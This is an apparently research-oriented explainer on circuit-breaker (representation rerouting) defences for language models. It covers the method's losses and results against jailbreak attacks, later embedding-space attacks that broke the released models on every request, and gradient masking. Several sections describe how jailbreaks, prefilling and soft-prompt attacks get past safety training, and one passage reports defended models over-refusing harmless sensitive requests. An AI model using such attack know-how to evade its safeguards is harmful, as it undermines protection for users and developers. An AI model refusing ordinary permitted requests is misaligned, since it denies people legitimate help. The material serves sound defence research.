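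The retain set contains examples of behavior the model should keep. For both models, Zou and colleagues used ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset and harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from XSTest. For Llama 3, they added examples of refusals so that the model would still turn down plain harmful requests in words. Because XSTest is in the training data, a low refusal rate on XSTest is weak evidence that an RR model handles harmless requests well.

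### The losses, with numbers

The original weights stay frozen, and only LoRA adapters in the first 21 layers change. Each training step compares the adapted model with the original at layers 10 and 20:

1. Run a batch from the circuit breaker set through both models and compute the rerouting loss.
2. Run a batch from the retain set through both models and compute the retain loss.
3. Weight the two losses, add them and update the adapters.

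With $a$ and $a'$ as before, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{a\cdot a'}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert a'\rVert}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert a - a'\rVert_2$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose the original activation for a harmful token is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. If training moves it to $(4, 3)$, the cosine is $(3\times4 + 4\times3)/25 = 0.96$, so the loss is still close to its maximum. At $(4, -3)$ the cosine is $(12-12)/25 = 0$, so the loss is zero. The opposite vector, $(-3, -4)$, has a cosine of $-1$, which ReLU also turns into zero. The loss therefore stops changing the activation once it is perpendicular to the original. This is probably sensible, because a reversed vector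 carries the same information with its sign changed.

The rerouting loss does not depend on the length of the new activation. If the original activation is $(3, 4)$, moving it to $(40, -30)$ gives a loss of zero, and moving it to $(6, 8)$ gives the same loss as leaving it unchanged. For a harmless token, the retain loss penalizes any change: moving $(3, 4)$ to $(4, 3)$ gives a loss of 1.41, and doubling $(3, 4)$ to $(6, 8)$ gives a loss of 5.

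The weights on the two losses change during training. At step $t$ of $T$,

$$c_{\text{reroute}} = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big), \qquad c_{\text{retain}} = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

For Llama 3, $\alpha$ is 10 and $T$ is 150. Training begins with nearly all the weight on rerouting. At step 75, the rerouting loss has a weight of 7.5 and the retain loss 2.5, and at the end both weights are 5. Training therefore first disrupts the model's harmful states and then repairs the damage to ordinary ones, though the retain loss never gets the larger weight. For Mistral, $\alpha$ is 5.

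With a batch size of 16, this took 20 minutes on one GPU, while R2D2 needed nearly 400 times as much GPU time.

The rerouting loss does not specify where a harmful activation should go. In a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, 4,095 dimensions are perpendicular to any given vector, and all of them satisfy the loss equally well. As a result, the model usually starts to write nonsense. Zou and colleagues suggest a refusal direction or the token that ends the answer as possible targets, but they left this for future work.

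They also checked when the break happens. When they prefilled a harmful opening, the activations at layers 10 and 20 departed sharply from the originals before the model had written a word. When one word of the opening was obfuscated, Mistral carried on for a while before breaking down. The norm of the activations often grew much larger too, although the loss doesn't require that, so an operator could detect the break and replace the nonsense with a proper message.

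### Results by attack

The table shows the success rates that Zou and colleagues reported on HarmBench. They used its classifier and checked the judgements by hand.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with RR | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
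| Jailbreaks from a tree search, reused (TAP-T) | 85.8% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG suffix | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation into six languages | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Continuous embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Directions added to activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
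| Average | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

No earlier defence had done this well across such different attacks, and the RR models had not been trained on any of them. R2D2 still did better on GCG, with 7.8%, and on translated requests, with 4.7%, but its average was 31.7%. Zou and colleagues did choose RR's training settings using stored attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, so the attacks were not completely new to the RR models.

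RR cut the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama 3 from 84.9% to 3.3%. This drop is expected from the argument about outputs, since RR trains on harmful answers and a prefill is the start of one. However, the test was fairly mild because it used the same kind of generic opening for every request, and Zou and colleagues note that an opening with specific harmful content can be more effective.

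The embedding attack on Mistral probably used a weak search. It succeeded 15.7% of the time, while PAIR, which only rewords the request, succeeded 23.3% of the time. Since tokens are themselves vectors, an attack that can choose any vectors should be able to do about as well as PAIR. Other researchers later changed the optimiser and the starting point of the search, allowed several generations per attack, and reached 100% on both models.

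Standard capabilities changed little. On MT-Bench, which tests conversational ability, Mistral's score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3's from 8.05 to 8.00. Llama 3's average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8% to 68.3%. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, fell by about two points for both models, but this is hard to see in the averages because most of the other scores barely changed.

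Zou and colleagues reported on Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations. Every attack in the table succeeded 0.0% of the time against it except the embedding attack, at 7.9%. They describe this as a reduction of about two orders of magnitude, though the average fell from 38.1% to 0.8%, a factor of about 48. Cygnet also beat the original model on MT-Bench, with 8.21, and on the knowledge and reasoning tests, with 71.9%. RR alone doesn't raise those scores, so something else in Cygnet must have, and we can't tell from these results how much of the robustness came from the circuit breakers. An outside attacker reportedly jailbroke the model in three hours.

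### Images and agents

An attacker can make nearly continuous changes to an image without access to the model's embeddings, since pixels can take almost any value. Zou and colleagues applied RR to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which answers questions about pictures, and tested it on 133 harmful image-text pairs. Their attack ran 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, changing each pixel by up to an eighth of the brightness range, to make the model likely to begin its answer by complying.

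| Defence | Harmful answers, unaltered image | Harmful answers, attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 91.0% |
| An instruction to refuse unsafe questions | 12.0% | 96.2% |
| RR | 2.3% | 14.3% |

The instruction worked when the image was not attacked, but was useless when it was. RR held up far better, and the model's scores on two tests of visual ability stayed within half a point of the original. Like the embedding attack, the image attack was designed to make the model begin its reply by complying, so it was poorly suited to defeating a defence that is meant to act after the opening.

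The researchers wrote 100 harmful requests for agents, which call external functions such as one that sends an email. They added harmful function calls to the circuit breaker set and ordinary ones to the retain set. Llama 3 complied with 58% of the direct requests before training and 8% after. When the tester forced the answer to begin with the function's name, which some providers let customers do, compliance fell from 82% to 14%. The model's score on a test of ordinary function calling rose from 74.8% to 76.0%.

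One in seven is still a high failure rate for software that can take actions. Zou and colleagues also limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and agents seldom finish their work in one turn.

### Why perpendicular and not random

Zou and colleagues tried several targets for the harmful activations before settling on the cosine loss. They compared the options by the average success rate of six attacks and by MT-Bench score.

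| Target for harmful activations | Llama 3: attacks succeed | Llama 3: MT-Bench | Mistral: attacks succeed | Mistral: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed random vector (RMU) | Training failed | – | 2.8% | 7.1 |
| A new random vector each step, entries centred on zero | Training failed | – | Not reported | Not reported |
| A new random vector each step, entries positive | 9.7% | 8.0 | 6.1% | 7.4 |
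| Perpendicular to the original (RR) | 2.5% | 8.0 | 7.0% | 7.5 |

The evidence supports the cosine loss on Llama 3 but is mixed on Mistral, where RMU's loss made the model more robust but worse at conversation. A developer could reasonably choose either for Mistral. The cosine loss is easier to use because the RMU loss has a target whose length must be tuned carefully.

That length may explain the failure on Llama 3. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) finds that RMU's forget loss does not converge when the activations are longer than the target vector, so the method is less effective in the middle and last layers. Layers 10 and 20 of a 32-layer model are well within those layers.

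Geometry probably explains the difference between centred and positive vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors with entries between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, so successive targets point in roughly the same direction. Two centred vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the target changes to an unrelated direction at every step and the model has nothing consistent to learn. RR avoids this problem by specifying only where the activation shouldn't point.

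The training data mattered as much as the loss. On Llama 3, adding harmful examples that get past the refusal mechanism lowered the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but MT-Bench dropped from 8.0 to 7.7. The published model was trained with refusals in the retain set, so it is somewhat less robust but better at conversation.

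### Coverage on the output side

Zou and colleagues tested the premise that a developer's training data can cover the range of harmful outputs. They divided the circuit breaker set into six kinds of harm, trained a separate model on each, and attacked every model with requests from all six. The table gives the attack success rate on the kind of harm each model was trained on and the average over the other five.

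| Harm in the training data | Llama 3: same harm | Llama 3: other harms | Mistral: same harm | Mistral: other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (a broad category) | 1.9% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Misinformation | 0.6% | 19.6% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Illegal activities | 8.2% | 18.1% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Harassment | 0.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% | 10.4% |
| Cybercrime | 4.4% | 48.6% | 3.8% | 19.4% |
| Chemical and biological | 1.6% | 50.8% | 0.4% | 25.0% |

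The protection transfers very well to other attacks but much less well to other categories of harm. A Llama 3 model trained on cybercrime gave harmful answers to 4.4% of attacks about cybercrime and 80.1% of those about misinformation. The undefended model averages about 43% in the main results on nearly the same six attacks, so training on cybercrime or on chemical and biological harms seems to have given the other subjects no useful protection. Broad categories transfer better than narrow ones, possibly because they include a mix of harms.

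Mistral's results were better than Llama 3's. When Mistral was trained only on chemical and biological harms, attacks on other subjects succeeded 25.0% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for the undefended model. Zou and colleagues conclude that its circuit breakers are fairly robust to changes in the kind of harm. The two models may differ because they had different training data. Llama 3's retain set included refusals, and the retain loss keeps the activations on those conversations from changing, which could stop the rerouting from spreading to subjects outside the circuit breaker set. Zou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

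Like R2D2, RR on Llama 3 fails on cases unlike those in its training data, but RR's gap is in the kinds of harmful output covered rather than the kinds of attack. This is a real improvement for developers, because there are fewer kinds of harm than ways of asking for it, and a company usually knows which harms worry it most. But the main results come from a model trained on all the categories it was tested on, so they provide little evidence about harms the developer forgot to include.

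The pattern also matters for the claim that RR removes a hazard. If RR had removed a general ability to assist with wrongdoing, training on one subject should have weakened the model's ability to help with others. On Llama 3, RR seems instead to have taught the model to associate particular subjects with breakdown. This is equally compatible with the model losing its knowledge of each subject and with it learning to detect the subject and scramble the activations.

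### Harmless requests that trip the breaker

A model that breaks down on harmful text may also break down on harmless text that resembles it. To test for this, Zou and colleagues took 500 harmless English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They searched the answers for refusal phrases and, for the RR models, for text improbable enough to be nonsense. With RR, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. R2D2 refused 10.6% of the requests, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6%.

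Zou and colleagues used the same requests to compare RR with a simpler alternative that monitors the model without changing it. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful answers from harmless ones by the activations at each token. If a probe flags any token, the software stops the answer and shows a refusal. They set the threshold for flagging so that this method wrongly refused about as many WildChat requests as RR did.

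| Defence | Mistral: attacks succeed | Llama 3: attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Original refusal training | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| RR | 11.2% | 3.1% |

These are averages over plain requests and four attacks. RR does better overall, although the larger probe stopped more of the embedding attacks and human-written jailbreaks on Mistral. The probes achieve most of the reduction without changing the model's weights, which suggests that much of RR's success depends on information about harm that was already easy to read from the activations.

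Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the probes in one respect. The attackers didn't know about the probes and didn't try to fool them, whereas GCG and the embedding attack optimised directly against the RR models. A hosted service could use both defences, since a probe can also monitor a model with circuit breakers.

WildChat was an easier test of over-refusal than OR-Bench. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, the research group Confirm Labs reports that circuit breakers raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on a sample from OR-Bench. That benchmark consists mainly of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, which models tend to refuse, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page. The post also reports successful attacks on the released circuit-breaker model.

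In the comments on the post, a reader asked why the two measurements disagreed so much, given that Claude 3 Opus refused far more than the RR model on WildChat. One of the people behind the post then ran five models on both sets:

| Model | Refusals on 200 WildChat requests | Refusals on OR-Bench sample |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B with RR | 9% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20% | 9% |
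| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The WildChat figures roughly match those of Zou and colleagues, so neither side had measured badly. The same person read the answers and found that most refusals on WildChat had nothing to do with danger. For instance, Claude declined to write stories about copyrighted characters or asked for clarification, and the automatic judge sometimes counted an ordinary answer as a refusal. Claude's 20% is therefore a poor standard for judging a safety method. RR caused the same kind of extra refusals on WildChat as on OR-Bench, but fewer requests in ordinary traffic provoke them.

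The commenters disagreed about what the RR model was reacting to. The person who ran the tests suspected that it now responded more to words than to meaning. Adding a promise not to break the law could make it refuse an innocent request, even one for treatment from somebody with Covid who was struggling to breathe. Another commenter replied that this could be only part of the explanation, because the model also refused a euphemistic question about killing one's boss and harmful requests in French. Both can be right, since a model may represent harm well enough to recognise a euphemism and still have such a low threshold for refusal that a mention of the law triggers one.

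A third commenter doubted that this was a flaw, because someone who asks for help installing software "without unauthorized access" is phrasing the request oddly, and refusing it does little harm. One commenter replied that any detector catches more attacks if it is allowed more false alarms, so part of the measured robustness may come from a stricter line between acceptable and unacceptable requests. That commenter still called circuit breakers a major step forward.

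The objection also matters for the comparison with probes. Zou and colleagues matched the two defences' false alarms on WildChat, where few requests are borderline. If RR refuses many more sensitive but harmless requests than a probe does, some of its advantage would disappear at a threshold that matched false alarms on those requests. The published comparison doesn't show whether this is the case, because it includes no OR-Bench results for the probes.

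## Attacks in embedding space

An embedding-space attack gives a model vectors chosen by the attacker, also called a soft prompt, instead of the embeddings of real tokens. Representation rerouting (RR) resisted such an attack well in Zou and colleagues' tests, but in July 2024 two other researchers improved the attack and broke both circuit-breaker models on every request.

### Searching over vectors instead of tokens

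Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, made the first systematic study of the attack on models with refusal training and on models that developers had trained to forget something. They left the weights alone and appended a few free vectors $v$ to the embeddings $e$ of a harmful request. They then adjusted $v$ to make a compliant opening $y$ as likely as possible:

$$\min_v\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(e \,\Vert\, v),\, y\big), \qquad v \leftarrow v - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_v \mathcal{L}\big)$$

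Here $F$ is the model, $\Vert$ joins two sequences, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as $y$ becomes more likely. This update closely resembles the search inside latent adversarial training, except that it does not project $v$ back into a ball, so the vectors can move any distance.

GCG tests hundreds of token swaps at every step, whereas a search over vectors follows the gradient directly and updates all the vectors at once. Schwinn and colleagues obtained the compliant opening after nine steps on average and reported that this was four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks on tokens. An attacker may not need gradients. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) describes a method that works without them and reports that it finds attacks faster than soft prompts do.

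Embedding-space attacks require a copy of the model. They don't work through an ordinary chat window, because the provider's software accepts text and looks up the embeddings itself. Fort (2025) points out partial exceptions in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*. Some systems convert images or retrieved documents into vectors and insert them among the token embeddings, so whoever supplies the image or document has some control over those vectors.

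### Aligned and unlearned models

Schwinn and colleagues attacked four open models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. When they optimised separate vectors for each request and counted a success if any answer generated during optimisation complied, the attack worked on at least 99.4% of requests for every model. For Llama 2, the rate was 68.5% when they judged only the first answer that began with the target text.

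They also optimised one set of vectors on 130 requests and tested it on the remaining three-quarters of the dataset. After 90 steps, the vectors worked on 93.6% of the new requests. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 steps to remove its refusals reached 88.8% and needed four times as much memory. The memory saved is one reason to use a jailbreak even when fine-tuning is possible, which Jain and colleagues had doubted anyone would do.

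These rates are probably too high, because Schwinn and colleagues searched the answers for refusal phrases, a method that Souly and colleagues found to greatly overestimate harm. The answers were fluent, though, and for three of the four models a separate classifier scored them as significantly more toxic than answers given without the attack.

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 questions about the books with checkable answers, the original model got 34.5% right and the altered one 3.6%. Schwinn and colleagues optimised vectors to make the altered model produce openings to its replies that did not contain the answers, and it then answered up to 30.9% of the questions correctly. With vectors fitted to a quarter of the questions, it answered 28.6% of the others correctly. Since the vectors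 were fitted without the answers, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

The attack accounts for only part of this result, however. Schwinn and colleagues counted a question as answered if any of several responses contained the right keyword. When they sampled 100 varied responses to each question without an attack, 27.8% of the questions counted as answered. Combining sampling with the attack raised this to 38.2%, more than the original model scored in one try. This way of counting also matters for the circuit-breaker results.

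### The re-evaluation of representation rerouting

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, were suspicious of the original figures because, in other areas of machine learning, attacks with no limit on the perturbation normally succeed every time. They took Zou and colleagues' own code and models and made three changes:

- They replaced plain gradient descent, which had been very sensitive to the learning rate, with the signed version in the formula above. They kept the learning rate.
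- They started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of identical letters. With the old start, the models produced the target opening and then went on repeating the letter.
- They had the model write an answer after every five steps of the search, 20 answers per request in all, and counted the request as broken if the judge flagged any of them.

| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B with RR | Llama 3 8B with RR |
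|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes require no extra computation, and Schwinn and Geisler did no tuning. The original search had evidently stalled before finding many successful attacks that it could have reached.

Schwinn and Geisler used the HarmBench classifier to judge whether answers were harmful, as in the original evaluation. They read 20 random answers from the attacked models and found one that the classifier had wrongly labeled harmful. They then read 20 that it had labeled harmless and found that three were harmful. They concluded that the classifier had probably not inflated the success rate.

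Forty answers are a small sample, and taking the worst of 20 answers magnifies the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, about a third of requests that receive 20 harmless answers will have at least one flagged. Schwinn and Geisler checked the one request where they had caught a false alarm, and several of its other answers were real successes. The true rate may be slightly below 100%, but judge errors seem unlikely to explain most of the rise from about 55%.

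### What 100% means

If each of the 20 answers to a request independently had a 14% chance of being harmful, at least one would be harmful $1 - 0.86^{20} \approx 95\%$ of the time. This is only an illustration, because Schwinn and Geisler's answers came from successive stages of one search and so were not independent. Still, it shows why the last row of the table doesn't mean that the models complied whenever someone attacked them.

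The 55% rate in the row above the last could mean that each request has about an even chance of getting through, or that the attack always works on about half the requests and never on the rest. If the latter were true, the rate would have stayed at 55% with 20 answers. It rose to 100% in the last row, so the attack succeeded at least once on every request.

Repeated sampling doesn't do this to RR without a strong attack behind it. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran GCG, which is restricted to real tokens, and counted successes over 1 and over 50 sampled answers:

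| Model attacked with GCG | 1 answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B with Qi and colleagues' recovery training | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

If every request to the circuit-breaker model had carried the same 2% chance of a harmful answer on each try, 64% of requests would have produced at least one in 50 tries. Only 11% did, which suggests that most requests had almost no chance of getting through. Recovery training looked nearly as good with one answer per request but much worse with 50. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also finds that success rises with the number of answers, with most of the rise coming early. The number of answers therefore explains part of the 100% figure, but the free vectors first had to make harmful answers likely enough for repeated sampling to find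 them.

Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% attack success on three models without circuit breakers: Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. They mention this in fairness to RR, since other models share the weakness. But when the attack succeeds every time on every model, its success rate can't show whether a defence made it harder. The three models are also poor controls because Zou and colleagues started from different ones.

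The middle row of the table is more useful for that purpose. Zou and colleagues' weaker attack had succeeded on 92.1% of requests for the original Mistral and 80.4% for the original Llama 3. The improved attack would presumably do at least as well on those models, but with RR it succeeded on only 57.2% and 51.7% of requests when each got one answer. RR may therefore still have given some protection, though confirming this would require running the improved attack on the original models.

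### Control grows with the number of free values

Fort measured how much of a model's output an attacker can control by freely changing its input embeddings. He gave small open models a context of random tokens and chose a random target sequence. He then optimised a perturbation to the first $a$ embeddings until the model produced the exact target or 300 steps had passed. A model is very unlikely to produce a random target without the perturbation, so the test isolates the attacker's control.

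The longest target that he could force half the time, $t_{\max}$, grew in proportion to the number of vectors he controlled:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{f a}{n}$$

The constant $\kappa$ depends on the model, $f$ is the fraction of each vector's numbers that the attacker may change, and $n$ is the number of different contexts in which one perturbation must work, each with its own target. For Pythia 1.4B, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers, $\kappa$ was between 119 and 128 depending on the estimate. An attacker free to change every number in one vector could thus dictate more than a hundred tokens. In another model, changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in one vector made the model answer a sum with "turtle".

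Fort's explanation counts bits. In a vocabulary of size $V$, choosing one output token takes $\log_2 V$ bits. A vector of $d$ numbers stored at $p$ bits each gives the attacker $dp$ bits. The number of input bits needed to control one output bit is then

$$\chi = \frac{dp}{\kappa\,\log_2 V}$$

For the smallest Pythia model, with $d = 512$, $p = 16$, $\kappa = 24.2$ and $V$ of about 50,000, this gives $8192/(24.2\times15.6) \approx 22$ input bits per output bit. On the same model, Fort also searched over real tokens and needed about eight of them to force one output token. A free vector therefore controlled about 200 times as many output tokens as a real token did. But real tokens were more efficient per bit, at about 8 input bits per output bit. Fort suggests this is because the model was trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors.

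The resistance $\chi$ differs by a factor of three between Phi-1 and Pythia 1.4B, although Fort stresses how little it varies between models. Both models have vectors of 2,048 numbers, and an attacker needs to set 48 of them per output token in Phi-1 and 16 in Pythia. Training can evidently change resistance this much without anyone aiming for it. Fort expects adversarial training to change it too, but the models he tested had at most 2.8 billion parameters and none had a defence like LAT or RR.

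If Llama 3 8B, with vectors of 4,096 numbers, fell in the same range, each free vector could make the model output between 85 and 280 tokens chosen by the attacker. A few vectors would then be enough to produce a whole HarmBench answer word for word. Such an attack would give no evidence about what information the model contains, because the model would only be repeating an answer the attacker had written.

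Unlike attacks of this sort, Schwinn and Geisler's optimised the vectors only to produce a compliant opening, as Zou and colleagues' version did, so the model itself wrote the rest of each harmful answer. Their result is therefore evidence against the claim that RR removes the ability to produce harmful output. The HarmBench judge counts a clear attempt as a success, so we can't tell how accurate or useful the answers were, but the models could plainly still write them.

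### Could any model pass?

A free vector can take the value of any real token's embedding, so an unlimited attacker can reproduce every text prompt that fits in the available positions, along with vastly more inputs that no text can produce. If a model still has a harmful capability and follows instructions, at least one of these inputs will very probably elicit it. Schwinn and Geisler therefore treat the attack as a sanity check. If a defence seems to withstand it, the first explanation to consider is a fault in the attack.

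A model could still pass the unlimited test if it produced nonsense whatever it read, or if it really lacked the capability. In the second case, vectors optimised for a generic opening would produce that opening and then nothing of value. Zou and colleagues aimed for something like the second case, so failing the test counts against RR. However, the test is too severe to rank defences that only aim to make jailbreaks harder to find.

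To compare defences, researchers could limit how far an attacker can move the embeddings, then raise the limit until each model fails. Suppose an undefended model starts to comply with harmful requests when its embeddings move by 5% of their usual length. If the defended version also fails at 5% under a thorough search for attacks, the defence only made the attacks harder to find. If it holds until 50%, the defence has moved harmful behaviour much further from ordinary inputs, and attacks with real tokens should be harder too. Xhonneux and colleagues trained against perturbations of 5 to 10%, so that range would be a natural place to start.

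Choosing how to limit an embedding attack is difficult. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) found that successful unrestricted attacks barely changed the length or direction of the embeddings, so they instead limited how many numbers the attacker could change and how precisely. The restricted attack still succeeded 65.6% of the time against their own circuit-breaker version of Llama 3.1, and 93.8% of the time against the ordinary model. Their finding also weakens a common defence of RR, which is that embedding attacks are unrealistic because the attacker has so much freedom. If small changes are enough, an attack may succeed without using most of that freedom.

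Fort's formula also suggests a limit on universal attacks, which use the same vectors for many requests. The attacker has to divide the available control among the requests, which leaves little room to build an answer to each into the vectors. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose universal attacks for this reason in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They tested nine versions of Llama 3 8B, including the released RR and LAT models, using perturbations to embeddings and hidden activations, fine-tuning, and ordinary prompts. Every safety-trained version was vulnerable to some form of tampering, but fine-tuning was generally the strongest form, so universal vectors may not have broken them all.

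Che and colleagues also tested whether the success of embedding attacks predicts the success of attacks that use real text. Across 65 models that had unlearned hazardous biology, the two success rates rose together. The link was weaker for a private set of attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, though pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text still clearly predicted the success of those attacks. The jailbreak experiments covered only nine models, too few to establish a correlation. Embedding attacks thus seem to give some warning of vulnerability to text attacks, but the evidence comes mostly from unlearning and from variants of a single model.

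The most restricted attacker can apply only one fixed change to every input. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests this kind of attack on models that perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Transplanting part of the unlocked model's internal state recovered 99% of the hidden performance when the lock was plain. After RR strengthened the lock, the same change recovered nothing, and the other fixed changes tested in the paper also failed. The capability was still there, since the password still worked and removing the RR adapter restored the plain lock. RR can therefore stop an attacker limited to one fixed change, but not one who can fit thousands of numbers to each request.

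## Gradient masking as an explanation of the early results

The first embedding attack on representation rerouting (RR) failed on most requests, but a slightly modified one succeeded on all of them, so the first attack had missed inputs that work. One possible reason is gradient masking, in which a defence looks robust because the attacker's gradients are uninformative, even though successful attacks exist.

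### Origin in image classifiers

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers, from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. The defences' designers claimed that each could withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the team broke six of those completely and one partially while staying within the limits set for attacks on each defence.

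They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and they distinguish three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of yes-or-no answers about whether it exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes no answer, so the slope is zero. The attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients.
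- Stochastic gradients depend on random choices that the defence makes for each input, such as how to resize an image. The attacker can average over many such choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, typically because the defence runs a long chain of computations on the input. The attacker can restate the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

RR adds neither randomness nor non-differentiable steps, so any masking would have to come from training. Athalye and colleagues note that networks can learn to produce misleading gradients without anyone designing them to.

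### How a flat loss stops an attack

Suppose an attacker controls a single number $x$, starts at $x = 0$ and wants to lower the loss

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(1-x)}}$$

The loss is almost exactly 1 at the start, 0.5 at $x = 1$ and 0.02 at $x = 1.2$, so a successful attack is close by. But the slope at $x = 0$ is only about $-4\times10^{-8}$. Plain gradient descent moves by the learning rate times the slope. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step is $4\times10^{-9}$ long, and reaching $x = 1$ takes about 12 million steps. Signed descent uses only the direction of the slope, so with a step size of 0.1 it reaches $x = 1$ in ten steps.

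Raising the learning rate doesn't fix plain gradient descent. A first step of 0.1 requires a learning rate of about 2.4 million. The slope then steepens, so the second step is 0.74 and the third is about 1.8 million. In this example the loss stays low however far $x$ goes, but a language model given an embedding that extreme would probably produce nonsense.

Signed descent works here because the gradient is tiny but points in the right direction. If a defence made the gradient point in the wrong direction, signed steps would move the attacker steadily away from the solution.

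### Warning signs in the evaluation of RR

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking, which are the first five rows below. The last three rows are symptoms we would expect from a flat loss like the one in the example.

| Sign | Evidence for RR | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited attacks succeed less than 100% of the time | The first embedding attack reached 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3 | Shown |
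| Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them | PAIR beat GCG on both models | Shown, but ambiguous |
| One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | No published test | Unknown |
| Random sampling finds attacks that gradients miss | No published test | Unknown |
| Allowing larger perturbations doesn't help | No published test on the released models | Unknown |
| Results depend heavily on the learning rate | Schwinn and Geisler report this without figures | Suggested |
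| Signed steps work better | They did, together with a new starting point | Suggested |
| Activations suddenly grow much longer | Zou and colleagues show this for a few prompts | Shown for lengths, unknown for gradients |

For image classifiers, the rule is that unlimited attacks always succeed. Schwinn and Geisler warned that this rule might not apply to language models, but it held for representation rerouting. The low initial attack success rates therefore show that the first attack was weak, but they don't explain why.

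Another defence has since shown the same sign. Easley and Farquhar train a model to represent a malicious instruction as if it were a harmless one. Their embedding attack on the resulting Gemma 2 9B model succeeds only 49.2% of the time, even with full control of the embeddings. They intend the attack as an upper bound on what an attacker can do, but a better search with the same control might succeed more often.

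PAIR succeeded less often than GCG on both original models, but two to three times as often as GCG after RR training. For an image classifier, this would be strong evidence of masking. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and find that skilled people routinely outperform automated attacks, so the evidence is weaker for language models. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that one jailbreak that needs only a conversation is highly effective against circuit breakers.

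Masking is one possible explanation for the reversal. Another is that GCG optimizes only for a compliant opening, while PAIR revises its request using a judge's score for the whole answer. RR is meant to let a model start an answer and then break down, which would hurt GCG more than PAIR.

We can't tell how much the switch to signed descent contributed to Schwinn and Geisler's result, because they also changed the starting point in the same run and published one figure for both changes. The switch also changed the step length, even though they kept the same learning rate, because only a plain step shrinks with the gradient.

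The original plain-descent attack had worked on most requests before RR training, so its settings were evidently adequate until then. Its success rate may have dropped afterwards because RR flattened the loss, but a real gain in robustness would produce the same drop.

### Why longer activations could flatten the loss

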